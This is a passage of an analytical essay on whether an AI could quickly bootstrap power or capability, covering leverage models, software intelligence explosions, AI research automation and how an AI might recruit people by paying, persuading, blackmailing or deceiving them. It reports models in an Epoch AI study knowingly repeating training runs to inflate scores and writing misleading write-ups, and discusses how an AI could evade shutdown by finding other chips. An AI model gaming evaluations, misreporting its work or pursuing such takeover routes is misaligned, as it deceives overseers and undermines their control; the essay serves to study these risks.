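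A wide range can also be crossed quickly. AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole human range at Go in three days. Vinding objects that this followed decades of work by many people on the hardware and algorithms. That fairly describes where the program's skill came from, but an AI that appears at the end of such a process doesn't have to repeat it. Jebari and Lundborg's argument would be stronger if it identified parts of techne that a machine could acquire only slowly. Tacit knowledge is the obvious candidate, because a machine can't learn it just by reading.

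Sotala thinks this obstacle will shrink. He describes tacit knowledge as mostly pattern recognition, which AI does well when it has enough examples, and he expects companies to install sensors that supply them. DeepMind's system had already made the power use of Google's data centres 15% more efficient, although engineers had tuned those centres carefully. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, then said that the company might ask Google for more sensors where the system lacked information. Businesses might eventually reorganise around their machines, so that the old know-how no longer mattered. But owners would have to choose to rebuild their workplaces over many years, which would do little to help an AI trying to gain power quickly.

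### Where extra intelligence pays most

In an addendum to his conversation with Baumann, Gloor suggested that being more intelligent than the competition helps most in environments that follow discoverable laws and are difficult enough to reward thought without being hopelessly unpredictable. These environments also offer variety, plenty of data and a lot left to discover. They contain things that earlier agents shaped for purposes the more intelligent agent shares. Insights transfer easily from one part to another, as when a program written for one computer runs on millions.

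By most of these measures, intelligence gives a much greater advantage in the modern world than it did in the Stone Age. The possible exception is room for discovery, which can shrink as knowledge grows. Gloor used poker as an example. He thought the best player of 2017 probably had a smaller advantage over the average player than the best player of 2012 had, because teaching sites and software had spread good strategy and brought the game closer to a solution. But he argued that poker is a narrow game whose easy discoveries people have already made, and that gaining influence in the real world is very different. He is probably right about the world as a whole, but some parts of it may resemble poker, such as financial markets where thousands of well-equipped firms look for the same mistakes.

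Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, approaches the same question as an economist might. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes that we study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can run short in a similar way:

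- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace;
- data, which particle physicists lack however ingenious they are;
- predictability, because some systems are chaotic;
- permission from people, including laws and habits;
- whatever the laws of physics forbid.

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them. He gives CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, as an example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise they could use it for general gene editing. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. However, cases like this are easy to pick in hindsight, because a discovery looks overdue once someone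 has made it.

Others think Amodei is either too cautious or too hopeful. One reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in open-ended, realistic environments. That may well be true, but diminishing returns can still add up to a great deal.

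Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, and could still lose a game if it started at a large enough disadvantage. The bootstrapping objection in effect claims that a new AI starts at such a disadvantage because it has too few resources.

### Does technical progress make a takeover easier?

Gloor inferred from his list that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. Vinding gave three reasons to doubt this. Everyone else would also be more capable, and closer to whatever limits exist. An AI would have more technology to master before it could take over. And society might understand the risks better and know how to counter them.

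Suppose that an agent's power is proportional to *I*^*s*, where *I* is its intelligence and *s* measures how strongly its surroundings reward intelligence. An AI ten times as intelligent as its rivals, on some suitable scale, then has 1.3 times their power if *s* is 0.1, 10 times if *s* is 1, and 100 times if *s* is 2. Tools that double everyone's power leave these ratios unchanged. Gloor's argument therefore depends on technology raising *s*. His list gives reasons to expect that it will, though in poker *s* probably fell.

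Vinding's first reason also depends on who the rivals are. Vinding quotes the engineer Ramez Naam, who argues that companies such as Intel are already superhuman intelligences that use their own products to design better ones, and that their growth has slowed as they have become larger. Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) describes a talk in which the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. If so, an AI would have to outdo whole societies.

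Yudkowsky thinks that people combine their intelligence badly. He points to an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents working together with help from four chess masters. But a crowd playing chess has to agree on a single move, whereas people in an economy can each do a different job, so Kasparov could not beat the rest of the world at making laptops.

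Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a recent version of Vinding's reply in *My response to AI 2027*. He criticises a scenario in which one leading AI rapidly gains overwhelming power. He objects that the leader's abilities surge in the scenario while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly where they were. This objection is strong if defenders can get AI nearly as good as the leader's and use it in time, but much weaker if the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

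Gloor and Vinding are partly answering different questions. Stronger rivals and a wiser society make it harder for an AI to become dominant, but not necessarily to start gaining power. An AI today has more text to learn from than one in 1950 would have had, and far more networked machines and paid services within reach. Vinding's second reason does concern the start, but people manage to use most modern technology even though nobody masters all of it. So technical progress has probably shortened the bootstrapping gap, whether or not it has made dominance more likely. People could lengthen the gap again by guarding the most useful tools, which is consistent with Gloor's argument.

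### A simple model of leverage

The following model is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *E* be an AI's leverage, in arbitrary units. Let *r* be the net return on leverage, meaning how much new leverage each unit brings in per year after paying for repairs and other upkeep. Greater intelligence makes *r* higher. Let *h* be the borrowed leverage that people or their machines supply each year. Then leverage changes at the rate

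d*E*/d*t* = *rE* + *h*

Suppose the AI starts with nothing, so *E* = 0. If *h* is also zero, the right-hand side is zero and *E* never grows, however large *r* is. Gloor's Stone Age machine was in this situation.

If *h* is positive but *r* is negative, upkeep uses up more than leverage brings in, so the AI has some power but depends on what it is given. *E* rises towards *h*/|*r*| and levels off. With *h* = 100 and *r* = −0.5, for example, it never passes 200.

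If both are positive, *E* equals (*h*/*r*)(e^(*rt*) − 1) after *t* years, and the time to reach a target *E*\* is

*t* = ln(1 + *rE*\*/*h*) / *r*

For a target of 1,000 units, this gives:

| Doubling time of leverage | *r* | Borrowed leverage per year (*h*) | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.693 | 1 | 9.4 years |
| One year | 0.693 | 100 | 3.0 years |
| One month | 8.32 | 1 | 1.1 years |
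| One month | 8.32 | 100 | 6.4 months |

Once *r* is positive, a hundred times more help saves at most 6.6 doubling times, because 100 is about 2^6.6. That is 6.6 years if leverage doubles every year, but 6.6 months if it doubles every month. Ord found a similar pattern in equations for AI that improves itself. Explosive growth requires a positive growth rate at every point, and adding a small constant usually matters only if growth would otherwise stop somewhere. In the leverage model, growth would not start without such a constant.

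The no-start version of the objection therefore requires *h* to be zero or negligible. The slow-start version can hold even if the AI gets plenty of help, as long as *r* is low. Its defenders should argue mainly about doubling times, which may differ greatly between money in an account and robots that have to build more robots.

The model's most serious omission is that people can withdraw *h*. Suppose that leverage doubles yearly, and people supply 100 units a year but stop after the first year. The AI then has 144 units and reaches 1,000 after 3.8 years, compared with 3.0 if people had kept helping. This short delay assumes that *r* stays the same, but much of the return may depend on people too. If they froze the AI's accounts or switched off its servers, *r* could become negative and *E* would shrink. Whether withdrawal works therefore depends on how much of the AI's leverage would keep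 producing returns without human cooperation.

Rivals also respond. Suppose the AI's rivals own the 1,000 units at the start, and their stock doubles every two years. An AI that doubles its leverage yearly with *h* = 1 would need 18.9 years to catch up, twice as long as before. If the rivals also doubled yearly, it would never catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof that extra options cannot reduce the best result an agent can expect, provided that they take no time or resources to acquire and everything else stays the same. But in practice, gathering resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke other people to act.

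The equation also keeps *r* constant. A cleverer AI might find better investments over time, or it might use up the good ones and slow down. The equation also assumes that leverage compounds continuously, but real investments produce returns in rounds. If each round takes six months, an AI can complete only two in a year, however clever it is.

Finally, measuring leverage with a single number treats money, data and machines as interchangeable. Amodei's air force could have a huge budget and still be unable to fly this week, because planes take time to build.

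## Can an AI become far more capable without changing the physical world first?

A data centre already has most of what an AI needs to improve AI. It has chips, electricity, staff who replace broken parts, and owners who want the work done. An AI that used these to make itself far more capable would not have to face the bootstrapping gap until it was well ahead of everyone else. In this scenario, usually called a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI through better algorithms and training while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

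### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

1. A company runs many copies of an AI on its chips and sets them to work on AI research.
2. The copies find better algorithms.
3. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce finds further improvements, and so on.

An AI workforce could be very large from the start. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, probably fewer than 10,000 people do research on the most advanced AI. If AI could match a competent engineer, the chips already in data centres could do the work of millions of engineers.

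Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on *k*, the number of times that algorithms double in quality when the total research done on them doubles, with the number of chips held constant. Quality means how much useful work the AI can do on a given chip. If *k* is 1, doubling the research doubles the quality of the algorithms, which doubles the number of digital researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes just as long. If *k* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last.

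Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. If AI does all the research and nothing else gets in the way, the next ones take:

| *k* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |

If *k* is 2, the formula gives infinite quality within 21 months, so some other limit must take effect before then. 80,000 Hours reports that estimates from past research allow for a *k* below 1, but that there is a good chance it is higher.

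Tom Davidson, whose growth model put a limit on what thinking alone could add to world output, estimated in 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year. At that rate, after three years' progress, chips that could run 10 million digital workers would run about 270 million, and the workers would be more capable too. Few people now expect this to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

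### A brain in a basement

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a much more extreme case, which he calls a "brain in a box in a basement", in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects somebody to discover a new kind of AI that, unlike today's language models, learns somewhat like a brain. He guesses that once it did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. It would also need so little hardware that a small team could build it without a giant data centre.

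Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. One basic design took people from stone tools to spacecraft, and it runs on about 20 watts. This proves that human-level intelligence can run on very little power, but not how soon anyone will find the right algorithm or whether the last stretch of research will be as short as he expects. Evidence from today's language models can't settle those questions either, because Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from something else.

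If he is right, an AI could become highly capable with almost no physical preparation and very little warning. But the basement is also the closest modern equivalent of Gloor's Stone Age, although it has mains electricity and probably an internet connection. To go from running on one computer to running a million copies, the AI would need other people's chips. It would therefore reach the bootstrapping gap sooner than an AI developed in a large company's data centre, where the chips are already installed.

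### Are good ideas too hard to find?

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) made an early case against the loop. It started from Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence, in which recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI puts its own intelligence into the work, growth is exponential. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the AI gains the same amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. This is the case in the table where *k* is 0.5.

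Benthall then looked at how an AI could get better at prediction, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. He found four ways, each with a limit:

- It could calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them before it sees any data.
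- It could get better data, but only by interacting with whatever it wants to predict.

After a while, then, an AI would need hardware and data from outside. This is the bootstrapping objection applied to capability itself.

Benthall's argument shows that limits exist, but not that they are close. 80,000 Hours' figure of a more than threefold gain each year on the same number of chips compounds to over 240-fold in five years. An AI can also produce some of its own data, such as programs and proofs that a computer can check without a physical experiment. Benthall's argument is stronger where computers can't check the answers, and he admitted that it was not decisive.

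The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that people who predict explosive growth in intelligence assume too much and offer too little evidence for it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one stubborn bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that energy and hardware are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance at chess. (That last point depends on the scale, as Elo ratings do.)

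Computer chips are one of Thorstad's main examples. Keeping up their usual rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. 80,000 Hours uses the same economic research to argue the opposite. Research effort grew 18-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold. One estimate from that research implies that doubling the effort makes chips more than five times better, which corresponds to a *k* of about 2.5.

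So the loop can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. Thorstad's demand for evidence is still fair. Software may not behave like chips, and people improved AI algorithms during years when they were also buying far more computing power, so it is hard to know how much they would have improved them without the extra computing power.

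### How much AI research can AI do?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives each task to an AI six times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

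In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

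A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knows the project might be much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Long tasks are expensive to test on people, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it estimated would take eight hours or more.

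Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress is slower where success is a matter of judgement. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

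Figures from real workplaces are more modest too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that the task lengths projected for an 80% success rate were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of the employees' requests may have been impossible, which would make the AIs look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

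OpenAI's own account is mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

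Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training an AI after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with a method people had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method, and neither had internet access.

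Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and their notes show they did so knowingly. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still couldn't match it. This suggests that coming up with the idea is not the only difficulty.

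However, the test favors humans, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and plenty of human ideas fail. It would be fairer to give a human team the same chips and see whether it found anything as good. Owen and Bye also note that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But even if the models were better researchers, their misleading write-ups would be a serious practical problem, because people would have to check everything.

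### Has the loop started?

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR (2026) estimated how much coding agents help researchers at Anthropic, where the output of code had risen eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time writing code, one standard economic formula implies that their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The other formulas also gave more than 2. All of them assume that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine can produce lines so easily.

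A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index they used, which combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

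Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

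That would be the best evidence so far that the loop has begun, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. In Epoch AI's own study of whether AI progress had accelerated, the metrics that sped up were likewise concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the work.

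The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a more alarming view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that judgement will improve as quickly as coding has. People still do part of step 2, by choosing what to try and throwing out results like Fable's. If AI could not replace them there, they would eventually limit how fast it improves.

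### Do chips limit the loop?

AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting for a turn. Digital researchers would also run on chips, leaving fewer for experiments. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to run its internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

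How much this matters depends on how easily good thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like this:

research speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *L* is the amount of thinking and *C* the amount of computing, both equal to 1 at the start, and *ρ* describes how well one can replace the other. The more negative *ρ* is, the harder it is to do without experiments. If *C* stays at 1, research speeds up by these amounts:

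| *ρ* | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| close to 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument is so hard to settle. The rows look much alike with ten times the thinking, whereas with a thousand times the fastest is 16 times the slowest. So if research speed doubled today, we would still have little basis for predicting whether progress would stall at twice the old pace or reach 30 times.

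Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches much the same conclusion. If chips were a very tight bottleneck, extra thinking should have made little difference at Anthropic, because its computing power had not been growing any faster. He thinks the twofold speed-up rules out that view, which he has seen economists endorse. The speed-up doesn't rule out a bottleneck that comes a bit later, which he always found more plausible. Some of the best algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so nobody could find them with a fixed stock of chips.

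Davidson now thinks an accelerating loop is more likely than he used to, but still considers either outcome plausible. He adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop never accelerated. In that case *k* would be too low for an explosion, but people would still have much less time to adapt.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This favours the software loop, but Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a model's final training needs only a moderate amount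 of computing, while finding out how to train it takes a great many experiments.

None of this makes new chips necessary at the start. Data centres already hold a large stock, and 80,000 Hours estimates that it roughly doubles every year without help from a superintelligence. A software loop that stalled after a few years' worth of progress could resume as more chips arrived. Chip production and electricity supply would then limit its pace, and the slow-start version of the objection would apply to capability as well as to power.

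### A lead inside the data centre

If the loop works and an AI becomes vastly more capable within a year, the objection would fail for capability but could still hold for power. The AI could do mathematics and write software at enormous speed, but it would still need a laboratory to develop a new drug. In the simple model of leverage, it would get a higher return on each unit but might have no more units than before.

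80,000 Hours imagines a point at which everyone has a hundred people with PhDs checking every small decision, and another chip no longer earns back its cost. It argues that without robots, the explosion would die down there. But that point might be a long way off, and an AI that wanted power would not need to be useful to everyone, since it might need only a few very good plans and somebody to carry them out.

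The loop also weakens the last step of the objection, that people will see the AI's effects coming. 80,000 Hours suggests that a single company could gain 10 or 100 times the intellectual power of the whole scientific community while daily life looked much as it does today. Outsiders would depend on the company to tell them about this, and Anthropic has already shown with METR how much a company may want to leave out.

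The company itself would have more control, because it pays for the electricity, owns the chips and can stop the research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of capability until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Companies could set those levels using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that this loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss much of what the loop produces.

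As long as the AI runs only on its owner's chips, the owner can end the loop by switching them off. To prevent this, the AI would have to either get people to keep those chips running or find other chips to run on.

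## Could people act on an AI's behalf?

People already run the power stations, replace the broken servers and carry the boxes. An AI that could get enough of them to work for it would not need to do physical work itself. In the simple model of leverage, this help is part of *h*. It can start growth, but people can also withdraw it.

### Four routes to human help

An AI could get people to act on its behalf by paying them, trading with them, persuading them, or receiving authority over them from someone who already has it. Paying and trading overlap, but an AI can pay people with money from any source, while to trade it has to keep producing something people want.

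| Route | What the AI needs first | How people could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Money, and an account or a person to hold it | Freeze the account or refuse the job |
| Trade | A product or service that people want | Buy from someone else or ban the sale |
| Persuasion | A way to reach people, and their attention | Stop listening or warn others |
| Delegated authority | An owner or official who lets the AI decide | Withdraw the authority |

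An AI could most easily get people to act for it by using authority delegated by its owner, because the owner supplies the money, the staff and a legal name for the contracts. But the owner can easily revoke that authority, at least while they understand what the AI is doing. An AI might also threaten people, as Baumann suggested, but a threat gives the victim a reason to go to the police.

### The case for borrowing a civilisation

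Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares answer the bootstrapping objection in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. They argue that an AI could use our supply chain until it developed something better. It could run on existing computers and use existing factories and laboratories to build the next generation of equipment, until it no longer needed people. They add that humans started with nothing on the savannah and still built an industrial civilisation, so a superintelligence that starts with one should have a much easier task.

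It probably would. But the human climb took about 300,000 years, so it tells us little about how long the easier one would take.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI could get help by paying, tricking or blackmailing people, or by asking them. It compares such an AI to crime bosses who run their empires from prison. It also mentions that a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, and that many users protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot that had flattered them. These cases show that software can get people to act even though it has no body. Still, going to a parade takes little effort, and a crime boss has usually spent years building a gang and a reputation before going to prison.

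In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat humanity. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so he estimates that the chips used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent chips to run more copies. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they would all cooperate against humanity. He asks us to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation through the internet alone.

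The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run:

copies running for a year = calculations used in training / calculations one copy uses in a year

Suppose one copy uses 10^14 calculations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The calculations in a training run of 10^30 would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, but those in a run of 10^26 would be enough for only about 30,000. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, so Karnofsky's starting population may be much too large. But companies own more chips than one training run needs, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025.

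This correction implies a shorter delay than one might expect. If better algorithms triple the number of copies each year and new chips double it, 200,000 copies become 300 million in about four years.

Karnofsky mainly argues that a population of AIs in a data centre could affect the outside world because people will put them to work throughout the economy for profit, and will let them make decisions and operate equipment. The AIs would not have to seize leverage, since their owners would already have given it to them. This is plausible, but it means the AIs' power would grow only as fast as businesses adopt them. The argument therefore responds to the no-start version of the objection but leaves much of the slow-start version unanswered.

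### Can an AI earn a living?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how much freelance work AI could do. They collected finished projects from experienced professionals, with the original instructions and files, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AIs received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

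In October 2025 the best AI passed on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, and two other leading models on about 21%. AI can clearly do work worth paying for.

But earning a living involves finding clients, agreeing prices and collecting the money, none of which the AIs tested by Mazeika and colleagues had to do. The projects also excluded physical labour and dealing with people. An independent AI would have to pay for its own computing too. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens, or fragments of words, that Fable 5.2 writes, so a $200 fee would buy at most five million. The projects in the index are worth about $144,000 in total. An AI that earned 41.3% of that would make about $59,000 before its running costs, enough to employ perhaps one person for a year.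 Many copies could take on many more jobs, but they would soon compete with one another and drive down the price.

Andon Labs, a research company in San Francisco, has gone further and let AIs run whole businesses. According to *World's first AI store manager* (2026), an AI called Luna was given $100,000 and signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired people to work in a shop, which opened in April. In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it.

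By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In an earlier trial, reporters had talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose except to advertise Andon Labs. A café in Stockholm apparently did better. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Andon Labs signed the lease and then gave an AI called Mona a budget and full authority. High sales don't guarantee a profit, though, and some customers may have come out of curiosity.

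Hiring was one of the easier parts for Luna, which found staff willing to work for an AI, with a human company guaranteeing their wages. Keeping money coming in was much harder. In the terms of the simple model, Luna had plenty of *h* but a negative *r*, so the shop could last only as long as its owners were willing to pay for it. A better AI might well make a profit, and the Remote Labor Index gives us reason not to assume that this will take long.

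### Persuading strangers

An AI without money could try to talk people into helping. The best evidence that AI argues well comes from four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The best could win £1,000.

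| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

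In the fourth experiment, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later, when participants made a new donation decision. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months.

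A chatbot in ordinary use had far less influence. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the covert campaign, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the open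 conversation.

So the two papers agree about what happens once an argument begins, but the covert chatbot rarely started one. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, so lack of exposure explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five comes from what those people heard, typically 54 words in passing instead of 212 words in a conversation about the subject. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

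Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. That fits the results from Velez and colleagues. These findings are less reassuring about an AI looking for helpers, because it needs to get particular people to do particular things rather than change the average opinion, as a political campaign does.

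Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to some serious request. An AI that asked a million people would gain 100 helpers. The other 999,900 would refuse, and if one in a thousand of them reported the request, the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports. An AI that could guess who was likely to agree would face much less risk, but neither experiment measured that ability. Nor did either test whether people would risk their jobs or their freedom for a chatbot, which is a much larger sacrifice than giving away part of a £1 bonus.

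Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Someone who believes they are doing ordinary work for an ordinary employer does not need to be persuaded. To deceive people this way, an AI would again need money and the ability to keep up the appearance of an ordinary employer, and forgetfulness like Luna's would be a serious handicap.

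### Directing people who already have jobs

An AI might gain more by improving what workers do than by recruiting new ones. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that AI direction could raise the world's physical output about tenfold before robots replace manual workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, for example, so that an AI could watch each task and give advice in real time. The estimate multiplies three gains:

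2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

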